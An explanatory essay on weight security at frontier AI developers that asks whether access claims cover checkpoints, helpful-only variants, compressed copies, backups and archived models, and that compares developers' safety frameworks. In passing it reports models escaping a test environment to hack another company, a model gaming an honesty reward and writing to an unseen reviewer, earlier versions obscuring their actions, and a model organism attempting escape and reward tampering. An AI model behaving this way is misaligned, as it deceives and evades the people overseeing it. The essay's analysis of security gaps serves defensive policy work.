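# Do Weight-Access Claims Cover Every Copy of a Frontier AI Model?

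## Weights, copies and access claims

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and a program uses them to compute the model's answer to an input. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of their time) mostly keep the weights to themselves and sell the use of the model. They also make access claims, which are statements to the public and governments that only certain people can reach the weights, under certain controls.

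A frontier model rarely exists as a single file. Training leaves behind saved checkpoints, researchers make altered versions for experiments, engineers compress the model to make it cheaper to run, and cloud companies hold copies in their own data centres. An access claim may be true of the version that customers use but false of a copy that nobody considered when drafting the claim.

The evaluation nonprofit METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve developers. Eleven of the policies include measures to keep unauthorised people away from model weights.

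The usual explanation of why this matters comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND. Weights are the product of expensive training. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while a finished model can process a thousand tokens (about 750 words) for less than half a cent. The figures are old, but they show how much more it costs to train a model than to use it. A thief who has the weights needs only chips to run them on and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network. RAND thinks the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Know-how is harder to locate, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes it as spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are a digital object, so it at least makes sense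 to ask where every copy is.

A stolen copy is also harder to control than a misused account. Someone who abuses an account still sends requests to the developer's servers, where filters can block answers, logs record the traffic and staff can close the account. The developer has none of these controls over a stolen copy, which runs on the holder's own machines. The copy keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but the holder can remove them with further training. The developer may not notice the theft, because a skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering the original file, as SecurityWeek pointed out in its coverage of RAND's work.

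### How one model becomes many files

Training runs in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. Pretraining is the longest stage for most models. The model predicts the next token over a very large body of text, and the training software adjusts every weight slightly to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to improve skills such as coding and to teach the model what to refuse.

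A training run lasts weeks or months and hardware fails, so the software saves the run's state at intervals. Each saved state is called a checkpoint, and engineers can use it to resume training or to run the model. A checkpoint from near the end of the run is almost the same as the finished model. One from before the safety training may have much of the finished model's capability but refuse few of the requests that the finished model would refuse.

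Developers also make variants on purpose, with different training, safeguards or uses. The best known is the helpful-only model, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on models that companies run internally, describes such versions as common at frontier companies, for staff and for evaluations. Testers can learn little about whether a model can help with a cyberattack if it refuses to try. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had configured both to be less likely to refuse hacking commands. A variant like that should be worth more to a thief than the released model, since the developer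 has already removed the safeguards.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller file contains different numbers, but it keeps most of the model's capability if engineers quantize it well.

Distillation trains a second model on the outputs of the first, which transfers some of the first model's capability without copying its weights. Whether Chinese companies have done this to American models became a diplomatic dispute in 2026, with senior US officials calling it theft. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* cautions that nobody outside the company knows how much of the ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work.

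A derivative is a model made from another by fine-tuning, quantization, distillation, or merging the weights of several models. Some derivatives are nearly identical to their parent, but a distilled model may have no weights in common with its parent.

### Custody and endpoint access

"Access to a model" can mean custody or endpoint access. Custody means holding a file of the model's weights, or controlling the machine that stores or decrypts it. Endpoint access means being able to query a model that runs on someone else's machines. All paying chatbot customers have endpoint access, but almost none have custody. Some researchers get deep access, which goes beyond ordinary queries. It can include the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input), its gradients (which show how each weight would change in training) or the ability to fine-tune it. Deep access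 can extend to the weights themselves, but much of it is possible while the developer keeps the file.

Reporting on Claude Mythos Preview shows the trouble with mixing these up. In April 2026, Anthropic opened the model to only about 40 companies because of its skill at finding security holes. A handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to it on the day of the announcement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that they guessed the model's location from what they knew of the company's past practices. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* specifies that the location was a URL and reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of impact on its core systems.

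That is unauthorised endpoint access. Neither account describes anyone copying a file. Yet the headline uses the word "leaked", which people use for weights that are circulating on the internet, and a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed concluded that China must have "breached" the model too. He also estimated that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. This is quite plausible if he meant access to endpoints, but nothing in the reporting supports the idea that thousands of people had custody of the weights, which would be a disaster. Anthropic's reassurance that there was "no impact on core systems" bears on whether someone took the weights, but hardly at all on who was using the model.

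So an official who asks "who has access to Mythos?" might hear "about forty companies" or "a small number of our staff", and both answers could be honest.

The owner of the servers can also withdraw endpoint access, whereas a developer that loses custody of the weights cannot shut off the lost copy. Governments can pressure the owner to withdraw access; Hindustan Times mentions that the Trump administration restricted access to Mythos in June 2026. But someone has to notice the unauthorized access first, and the Discord group reportedly still had access two weeks after the launch. Endpoint access can also do harm, because enough queries make distillation possible, and RAND counts distillation among the ways to steal what the weights contain.

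### RAND's security levels

People in the field mostly compare how well developers guard their weights by using five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024. RAND designed the levels to fit the voluntary safety frameworks that developers were then starting to publish. Each level describes the attacks a system can likely stop. SL1 covers attacks by amateurs, and SL2 adds most professional but opportunistic attempts. SL3 adds attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 adds most standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations, and SL5 adds most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, and a nonprofit task force now wants to make it available by 2028 or 2029. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic's 2025 description of its protections as suitable against sophisticated non-state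 attackers suggests about the same level.

A security level applies to a system, so a model stored on several systems has a level for each. RAND warns that a thief can still take the weights from an additional, less secure copy, however good the rest of the security is.

### What an access claim has to specify

Suppose a developer publishes this sentence about an imaginary Model M:

> Access to the weights of Model M is limited to authorised staff and needs a second person's approval.

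The sentence about Model M is hypothetical, but companies have made similar claims. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it listed "two-party authorization for model weight access" among more than 100 controls. VentureBeat reported that Meta committed to limiting access to its unreleased frontier weights to people "whose job function requires" it. Checking a claim like this requires knowing which model, copies, people and controls it covers, and over what period. The sentence about Model M is vague on all five.

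"Model M" could mean the exact file behind the public product, or everything the developer has made from it. Developers draw this line themselves. The task force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies its strictest rules to "covered models", which are frontier models above capability thresholds that the organisation itself designates. If the developer distils M into a smaller model and gives it a new name, a claim about "Model M" does not obviously cover the smaller model.

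Even when it is clear which model a claim covers, copies of that model may be in several places. RAND distinguishes five environments that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations where another organisation runs the model itself. The claim about M mentions none of them. A reader will probably assume that the weights are in one secure place, and the developer may have assumed this too. A register of copies, if complete, would show every device and location that holds the weights.

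A claim that only "authorised staff" can reach the weights is close to circular, since anyone with permission is authorised. The useful facts are how many people have permission and whether they all work for the developer. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the number. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless it falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. According to Thiergart and colleagues, training, running and fine-tuning a model all require direct access to the weights, as does mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside the network, and this increases the number of people who need it. Contractors and a cloud host's administrators may also be able to reach the weights, even though they are not the developer's staff.

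Requiring a second person's approval is a real and well-understood control. Anthropic says that nobody has standing access to its critical systems, and that anyone who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. RAND places multiparty authorisation at SL3. The sentence about M doesn't specify which act needs approval. It might be copying the file, logging in to a machine that holds it, or starting a job that loads it. The servers that answer customers read the weights all day without a coworker approving each read. RAND also warns that systems with multiparty authorisation commonly have an emergency route around it.

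Some controls are less effective for smaller copies of a model. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights, reasoning that such a large file would take long enough to get out that someone would notice. A copy quantized from 16 bits to 4 is a quarter of the size, so it would get out in a quarter of the time. A limit strict enough for the full model may therefore be too loose for the compressed copy.

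An access claim may also cover only part of the time that copies of a model exist. Model M existed before its launch, and copies of it will probably exist after the developer stops selling it. If the approval rule began on launch day, it did not cover access to checkpoints in the months before. An outsider who checks the rule in June learns only how it worked that month.

### True of the release, false of a copy

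Suppose the developer of Model M restricts access to the released weights exactly as it claims. Ten engineers can request access, and each request needs a colleague's approval. However, a checkpoint from the last week of reinforcement learning, which is nearly the same model, is still on the training cluster's shared storage, where anyone with a cluster account can read it. The developer's claim is true of the weights that serve customers but not of this checkpoint.

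RAND treats theft from stray copies as a known route of attack, and mentions leftover training checkpoints, backups, and copies that a researcher meant to keep only temporarily. Its examples come from ordinary data breaches, such as the theft of Uber's user data from backups in a less secure environment. They show that the pattern is common, but not that anyone has stolen a frontier checkpoint this way. There is some sign that stray copies of weights exist. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Even SL2 prohibits this, since it requires weights to stay on servers.

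The other case is a real leak from early 2024. Around 28 January, an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on the message board 4chan. Within days, VentureBeat reported, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old Mistral model. Even compressed, it matched or beat Mistral's best open model on most measures in the first community tests, according to The Decoder. Other users soon circulated an unquantized version and discussed fine-tuning it further.

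Mistral's chief executive said the company had distributed this model "quite openly", so the episode is weak evidence of how a developer's closely guarded weights would fare. It does show how custody can fail, because the leaked file was a derivative and the person who leaked it worked for someone else. Even if Mistral had required two signatures for every access by its own staff, the leak would not have broken that rule.

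## Listing the copies of one model

Most copies of a model exist before its launch, and training software makes many of them automatically. In this example, the imaginary Model M has a trillion weights and trains for 90 days.

### Checkpoints from training

During pretraining, the software saves the weights along with running records kept by the optimizer, the part of the program that decides how far to move each weight. A run cannot resume smoothly without these records. In a common set-up, a full checkpoint needs 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight itself, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 each for running averages of the weight's recent gradients and of their squares. A full checkpoint of M therefore takes about 14 terabytes, against 2 terabytes for the weights alone. If the software saves one every four hours, it makes six a day and 540 over the run, and keeping them all would take about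 7.6 petabytes.

Figures from real training runs are close to these assumptions. BigScience, a research collaboration, trained BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, in 2022. It reported 329 gigabytes for the weights and 2.3 terabytes for a full checkpoint, or 13 to 14 bytes per weight depending on the definition of a terabyte. Its software saved a checkpoint every three hours. BLOOM is now small and old, and a developer that trains at lower precision would need fewer bytes per weight. Developers don't have to delete checkpoints for lack of space. Meta reported in 2024 that the storage system behind its Llama 3 training had a capacity of 240 petabytes, about thirty times what M's 540 checkpoints would fill. Developers probably still delete most checkpoints, keeping the latest few for recovery and a more widely spaced series for research, but they seldom publish their rules.

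An early pretraining checkpoint is worth little to a thief, because the model has not learned much yet. A late one could be worth more to a rival developer than the released model, because with the optimizer state the rival could resume training from that point.

The base model is the model at the end of pretraining. It predicts text well but follows instructions unreliably. The developer builds every later version from it, so they keep it for as long as they might want another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, for instance, discusses what testing a new model would need if Anthropic fine-tuned it from the base of Claude Opus 4.6, a model already on sale. A thief who stole the base model would have to fine-tune it, but that costs far less than pretraining.

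Reinforcement learning produces another series of checkpoints, and the older ones are useful for more than recovering from hardware failure. In February 2026, staff at Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, which was still in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it abandoned three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training tasks.

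That left a side branch of the model that no customer ever used. At one save every four hours, three days would produce 18 checkpoints. Anthropic does not say whether it deleted the checkpoints from its branch, and researchers who study this kind of cheating would have good reason to keep them. If Anthropic had deleted each checkpoint once a newer one existed, it could not have rolled the model back, so a developer can't solve the problem of old checkpoints by keeping none.

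Old checkpoints can also behave worse than the finished model. In its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing.

Automated accounts run the jobs that read and write all these files. Anthropic says that an effort it began in April 2026 reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to the systems where it keeps weights and customer data. Some accounts evidently had such access before then, which seems to conflict with the company's claim that nobody has standing access to its critical systems, unless it defined "critical" narrowly.

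Near the end of training, the developer selects release candidates and tests them. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested the final candidate and several snapshots from different points in training, some with broad safety training and some helpful-only. A rejected candidate may be useful for only a few weeks, but it is nearly as capable as the model that replaced it, and it may have been rejected for bad behaviour.

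### Variants for testing and research

Anthropic makes a reduced-refusal variant, its term for a helpful-only model, of each production model that it tests. Its staff use these variants to measure dangerous capabilities, to produce training data for the classifiers that block misuse, and to play users with dangerous knowledge in automated tests. A variant may stay in use after it has served its first purpose. For example, Anthropic used the reduced-refusal variant of Opus 4.5 to audit the reduced-refusal variant of its successor, Opus 4.6.

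The assessment found almost no open refusals, even where the instructions told the model to refuse. The rare exceptions concerned suicide methods and the handling of model weights. The variant was much more lenient than usual when grading other models' cooperation with harmful requests. It was also significantly more willing to go along with instructions that described it as having already copied its own weights out of the company. Anthropic saw "mild causes for concern" but little sign of severe or hidden problems. The introduction to the assessment calls the variant a version of Opus 4.5, while the heading names Opus 4.6. The heading is probably right, since the results compare the variant with Opus 4.6. An internal register can contain the same kind of error.

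Some safeguards are separate from the weights. Anthropic's generally released models come with classifiers that check inputs and outputs for prohibited cyber activity, and the company reduces those checks for some outside testers. Switching off a classifier doesn't create a new weights file, and a stolen copy of the released model would not include the classifiers. Losing safeguards can make a large difference. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help.

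Other variants are more capable than the released model in a dangerous field. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the example of GPT-5.4 Cyber, which OpenAI fine-tuned to be better at cyber work and less restricted, and which it offers to vetted defenders. GPT-5.5 Cyber, announced three weeks later, is mainly more permissive and isn't meant to be much more skilled. Developers also fine-tune models on biological data, for example, to find out how dangerous a model could become in the wrong hands. Such a variant might exist only during a study, but as long as it exists, tests of the released model understate the capabilities a thief could get.

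Alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue goals their developers did not intend, sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave and call the result a model organism. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 reinforcement learning environments that models could cheat in, to see whether cheating there leads to worse conduct elsewhere. It did in tests where another language model simulated the results of every action. The trained model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward or give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The researchers ran the same tests on the model as it was before the extra training, so they needed at least two copies. The main risk from a model organism is probably accidental connection to real tools rather than theft, because a thief who wanted a badly behaved model could make one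 from an ordinary copy.

Interpretability researchers often need only a copy of an existing version that they can load into their own software to record the activations. The copy behaves exactly like the original, but it adds risk because it may be on a different system, accessible to different people, and may stay there until someone remembers to remove it. Investigations can also cause a copy to be kept longer. After its models broke into real systems during cyber tests, Anthropic began rerunning the models in altered environments and inspecting their internal states. Such work requires the versions that were involved, even if the company now uses newer ones.

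### Serving copies, students, backups and retired models

Once M is on sale, engineers will probably quantize it. At 4 bits per weight, it shrinks to half a terabyte, and every group of chips that serves customers loads a copy into memory. These serving copies may be the most numerous, though their number changes with demand. They add no capability, but they increase the risk of theft because there are more machines to protect and the smaller file is easier to move.

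A distilled student is smaller still. If the developer trains a 25-billion-weight student on M's outputs, the student takes up 50 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. It will be much less capable than M, and it may not refuse the requests that M refuses.

| Form | Bytes per weight | Size for Model M | Copies usually in this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB | Saves during training |
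| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB | Base model, release candidates, research variants, archives |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | Serving copies |
| 25-billion-weight student at 16 bits | 2 | 50 GB | Cheaper products, narrow internal tools |

Anthropic does not publish weight counts for its models, but it refers to "multi-terabyte model weights", which fits a model of roughly M's size or larger.

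Storage administrators, or their software on a schedule, may back up any of these files. A backup adds nothing to what the model can do, but it may survive the deletion of the original. If a researcher deletes a model organism in March and the backup system keeps its files for a year, the model organism still exists in December, though the researcher may sincerely report that it is gone.

In November 2025 Anthropic pledged to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and concern for the interests that models might have. The February report lists 19 Claude entries, going back to Claude 1, so the archive is already sizeable. The oldest models would be of little use to an attacker today, but the archive will soon hold more useful ones,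 because models as strong as Mythos will retire too. A retired model also earns nothing, so its owner has less commercial reason to keep moving it to better-protected systems. The pledge is good for research, but it commits Anthropic to protecting each model's weights indefinitely.

### Anthropic's inventory

The February report also has an appendix with eight entries covering the models Anthropic serves to customers or its own staff. Three entries are single products (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5). The other five are categories: older commercial models, Claude Gov (for US national security customers), other fine-tuned models, internal models, and small models for narrow purposes such as detecting misuse. For each entry, Anthropic describes which services the models run on, how people use them, how capable they are and what it knows about their alignment.

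Anthropic marks two of the categories "Not evaluated" for alignment: the other models that it or its customers fine-tuned, from starting models no more capable than Haiku 4.5, and the small models for narrow purposes. Anthropic was mostly assessing the risk of sabotage, and neither category looks alarming in that respect. But a small model that detects misuse could be worth stealing, because an attacker with a copy could practise getting past it without anyone watching.

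Anthropic states that the appendix does not list each model individually, since many categories contain a large number of models that it believes pose low risk whatever their alignment, because they can't do much or are rarely used. This makes sense for a report about what models might do of their own accord. It works less well for theft, because a thief can ignore Anthropic's limits on how a model is used. For example, Anthropic considers its reduced-refusal variants unlikely to commit sabotage partly because staff don't generally use them in Claude Code, its coding tool, but someone who stole one could use it for anything.

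The grouping also hides how many sets of weights an entry covers, which could be one or dozens. *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises the appendix as an example of a public inventory, but notes that the "Claude Opus 4.6" entry seems to cover versions of the model even if they differ from the public one and Anthropic never plans to release them.

A list of served models omits checkpoints, base models and backups by design, because they don't respond to users. Mythos Preview was in reinforcement learning in the same month as the report, and none of the eight entries clearly covers a model still in training. Anthropic could truthfully write that no internal model exceeded Opus 4.6 in capability while checkpoints of its successor were accumulating on the training cluster. Judging a weight-access claim requires knowing which files exist, but the appendix lists only the models people are using.

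### Model 1 and Model 2

By August 2026 Anthropic was running a model internally that was stronger than anything it sold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of that month covers two unreleased models, called Model 1 and Model 2. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) calls both successors to Mythos 5, which is a little misleading for Model 1. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, summarises Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos 5 and not due for wide use even inside the company.

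A promise about the weights of Anthropic's released models would have left out Model 2, the most capable model in the report. thezvi reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a general index of capability it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress at recent rates. thezvi suspects that the index understates Model 2's capability, because Anthropic may have built it for internal work without focusing on general skills. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company has no plans to release it.

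Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 is one of these. The public knows of two such versions, but the total is not public. The August report's misalignment analysis has about a page on "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2". The report describes the situation as of 15 July, and Anthropic expects to publish these reports every three to six months, so a variant could be created and discarded between two reports without appearing in either.

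The preservation pledge might apply differently to the two models. Model 2's heavy use across the company seems to count as "significant internal use". If so, Anthropic has promised to keep its weights indefinitely. Model 1 may not qualify. Most exploratory versions would not qualify either, so Anthropic is free to delete them or stop keeping track of them.

### Triage for every internal model

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should keep a full inventory of the models they run internally, including internal derivatives of public ones, and automatically triage every entry to decide which models need a full evaluation. Developers tend to test the models they mean to release, so a derivative that a few safety researchers use may never go through the evaluations that would show it needs stronger protection, even if it is more dangerous than the public flagship. The triage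 would be based on what the model can do, which internal systems it can reach, what a thief could do with it, what damage it could cause from inside the company and, for a derivative, how it differs from its parent. Models that pose more risk than the public flagship would then get stronger security by default.

Anthropic already has a rule of this kind for sabotage. In its February report, Anthropic expects nearly every newly fine-tuned model that it deploys widely to get a new alignment audit. The exception is a small "patch" that uses less than 5% of the fine-tuning compute of an already evaluated model, and that Anthropic has good reason to think leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged. Anthropic also accepts small-scale use before an audit if someone oversees or monitors what the model does. This is sensible for sabotage, where harm depends on how much work people hand to the model,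 but the theft of a model is just as bad when it has few users. It may also take very little fine-tuning to remove refusals, so a compute threshold on its own would exempt some of the variants that most need attention.

The obvious objection to an inventory is the burden on staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that proposals which ignore this burden will lead to more inertia, and it recommends surveying employees about how tighter security would affect their work. It doesn't estimate the burden of the inventory itself, which would depend heavily on how often researchers make new variants and how long they wait for clearance, since a researcher who makes ten variants in a week will not wait three days for each.

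Anthropic's review of its training environments suggests what could go wrong. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new reinforcement learning environments faster than its automated review could vet them. A person had to judge every environment the system flagged, and a backlog built up. Anthropic froze changes for about a month, rebuilt the process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Models differ from environments, and there may be fewer of them to review, but a triage system for models would probably also stall when busy people had to judge the concerns it flagged. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that AI could do some of this work, with precautions against the reviewing model colluding with the models it reviews.

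Much of this work is avoidable if copies inherit their classification. The developer could treat M's 540 checkpoints as one entry, protect each as strictly as the finished model, and ask for a separate assessment only when someone removes safeguards, adds a dangerous capability or moves the files to another system. This overprotects the early checkpoints, but that causes little inconvenience because hardly anyone needs them. It is more inconvenient for research variants, because the people who make them want to change them quickly and share them with colleagues. Separate assessments would also be most informative for these variants.

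## What developers' frameworks protect

An access claim usually summarises a longer document. Most large developers publish a safety framework explaining how they test models for severe risks and what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in fields such as bioweapons or hacking at which a model needs stronger protection. Developers revise the frameworks often, so a claim that relies on one needs a date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

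Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to meet California's SB 53 and other regulation. Anthropic says the framework covers how the company protects model weights. It also covers more kinds of risk than the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, whose thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic assesses hacking under the compliance framework, but the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for it. If Anthropic fine-tuned a variant only to be better at hacking, the variant would cross no new threshold in that policy.

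### Which files count as the model

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is the most explicit about checkpoints. It treats checkpoints and versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly "from the same foundational training run". The imaginary Model M's 540 pretraining checkpoints, base model, release candidates and helpful-only variant would therefore count as one model. The distilled student is harder to classify, because its abilities come from M but its weights come from a separate run.

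The definition groups the files but doesn't guarantee that they all get the same protection. Google adds that "model" may also refer to a single checkpoint or version, so a sentence about securing "the model" could mean the whole family or only the version that Google tested.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, presumes that a modified model inherits the original's risk rating if the modification is "non-material" and increases a dangerous capability. The modified model then needs at least equivalent safeguards. Meta's examples of such modifications are fine-tuning, connecting the model to tools, and adding scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through many steps). The framework doesn't define "non-material", and the clause doesn't mention changes that remove refusals without adding capability, although Meta makes such helpful-only versions for its own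 tests. A helpful-only version should still get the original model's rating, because Meta bases ratings on what a model can do before any safeguards.

Meta's definition of frontier AI covers only models that it is "developing for deployment". Deployment includes use by Meta's own staff, so an internal model like Anthropic's Model 2 would count. It is less clear whether the definition covers a model organism that only three researchers use.

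Anthropic sorts models by AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 is for models that could give meaningful help with Anthropic's priority threats "if fully accessible". Its security programme protects "ASL-3 model weights". On a natural reading, "if fully accessible" includes the helpful-only variants, since the test is what someone could do with the model if nothing restricted its use. But Anthropic does not list variants or checkpoints in the security appendix of its February 2026 report.

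On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says more broadly that two-party controls protect "models", without limiting this to ASL-3. The statement comes under a heading about security during external testing, so it may be narrower than it looks.

The table compares the four frameworks. The Anthropic row draws on the policy's table of thresholds and the security appendix of the February report. The OpenAI row draws on the clauses that METR quotes from version 2 of the company's Preparedness Framework.

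| Developer | What it protects | What triggers protection | Does it bind before evaluation? | Variants and derivatives | Copies held by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "ASL-3 model weights" | Ability to help with a priority threat | Not stated, but Anthropic adopted ASL-3 early | Silent | Silent |
| OpenAI | "Covered systems" | Reaching a High or Critical threshold | During development, once the system reaches the threshold | Silent | Silent |
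| Google | Model weights | An assessment that the model has reached a critical level | Partly, through early alerts | Checkpoints and versions named; distillation not mentioned | Silent |
| Meta | Weights of models it develops for deployment | A high or critical risk rating | Partly, through provisional ratings | Non-material modifications inherit the rating | Silent |

"Silent" means only that the framework doesn't mention those copies. A company may protect its backups very well and still leave them out of a policy about catastrophic risk, but an official can't cite that policy as evidence of the protection.

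The last column has the fewest entries. Google and Meta both discuss publishing weights openly, but neither has a rule for secret weights that another organisation stores. Anthropic gives outside evaluators access through its API, so they don't hold the weights. The cloud platforms that serve its models are a separate case, which is disputed.

### The timing gap

Most frameworks call for stronger protection after the developer finds a dangerous capability, but the model and its checkpoints have that capability before anyone finds it. METR quotes Amazon, for example, as promising safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Microsoft uses a capability assessment to rate a model from low to critical, then uses the rating to help choose safeguards.

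Suppose Model M becomes able to give serious help with cyberattacks on day 60 of its 90-day training run, but the developer first tests for this on day 90. By then the training software has saved 180 checkpoints with the capability. If staff need two weeks to run the tests and agree on what the results mean, those checkpoints keep their old level of protection until day 104. Real capabilities emerge more gradually, and some only appear during reinforcement learning, but a late checkpoint stolen on day 85 would still be nearly as useful to a thief as the model tested on day 90.

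When the developer tightens security on day 104 in response to the finding, someone must apply the new rules to the 180 old checkpoints as well as to the finished model. Google's definition helps because it counts them all as one model. But if a researcher copied a checkpoint to another system on day 70, nobody can apply the rules to that copy unless somebody knows about it.

OpenAI comes closest to closing the gap. Under the clauses that METR quotes, a system that reaches a High threshold needs "appropriate security controls" while OpenAI is developing it, as well as safeguards before deployment. A system that reaches a Critical threshold needs safeguards "even during the development", so OpenAI can't avoid the obligation by keeping the model in-house. The wording is also stricter than Amazon's. Amazon's duty begins only when an evaluation shows that a model has reached the threshold, while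 OpenAI's begins when the system reaches it, so an auditor could fault OpenAI for the period before it noticed.

However, OpenAI can only act on what it knows, and the clauses set no timetable for testing during a run. The Critical clause requires "safeguards", which could mean monitoring what the model does rather than restricting who can copy it. It doesn't specify whether the safeguards must cover checkpoints saved before the model reached the threshold, backups, or variants that researchers have already made.

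Google and Meta try to find out sooner. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, to warn that a model might reach one before the next full assessment. A full assessment is due before a new model's first release outside the company. Google also does lighter checks for big changes in capability after each round of post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). A low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, can go ahead without the full assessment if Google's internal reviewers accept the remaining risk. The deadline is also less useful for a model that Google never releases, although Google says it manages risk throughout development.

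Meta estimates a new model's abilities by comparing it with similar existing models, and it gives provisional ratings for hacking. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta treats it as high-risk until harder tests determine its rating. A high rating calls for heightened access controls on the weights, so the stricter rules should begin before testing ends. Applying them early seems a sensible way to handle uncertainty, and the burden is small if the harder tests are quick.

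Meta is vaguer about the period before any rating. It says that strong weight security is "important" when it is developing a model that may enable a catastrophe, and then that it maintains a baseline of controls for the frontier models "we release". Read literally, only the second statement is a commitment, and it doesn't mention models that Meta trains but never releases.

The surest remedy is to train every new model in an environment that already meets the required level of protection, so that finding out late that a model needs that level does no harm. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7, its latest model at the time, did not need ASL-3, but that the company had started work on the standard because later models might. It then released Claude Opus 4 under the new protections.

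The same gap recurs at each higher security level. Google recommends RAND's SL3 once its models have substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 once they can replace any of its teams of AI researchers at similar cost. Its listed measures for SL4 include isolating the weights and strengthening data centre security, which no developer could complete within a week of a worrying test. For models that could stand in for scarce experts in novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security across the industry, but itself plans for protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3. It says one company cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone, because rivals with weaker protections would set the pace of development.

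Required protection can also fall while the model stays the same. Google may lower a recommended level if other companies' public models have similar capabilities and weaker security, reasoning that a theft would then add little to the danger. That is defensible as an estimate of risk, but it means another company's release could weaken the rule behind an access claim that people rely on.

### Anthropic's ten controls

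Frameworks mostly set goals, but in February 2026 Anthropic also named ten "notable" controls and briefly described each. The last column below is an inference from those descriptions about when a particular copy would benefit from each control.

| Control | What it does | A copy benefits if |
|---|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth limits | Slow down data leaving sensitive environments | It is in one of those environments |
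| Two-party approval | Requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights | Anthropic treats the file as model weights |
| Binary allowlisting | Lets only approved software run on employees' devices | The attack comes through such a device |
| Hardware security keys | Stop logins with phished credentials | Reaching the copy requires such a login |
| Device authorisation | Lets only approved, Anthropic-managed devices log in to systems containing weights | Anthropic knows that the system contains weights |
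| Cloud storage restrictions | Block writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter | Someone tries to move it out that way |
| Short privileged sessions | Make privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour | The attacker uses such an account |
| Network segmentation | Separates more sensitive systems from less sensitive ones | It is on the more sensitive side |
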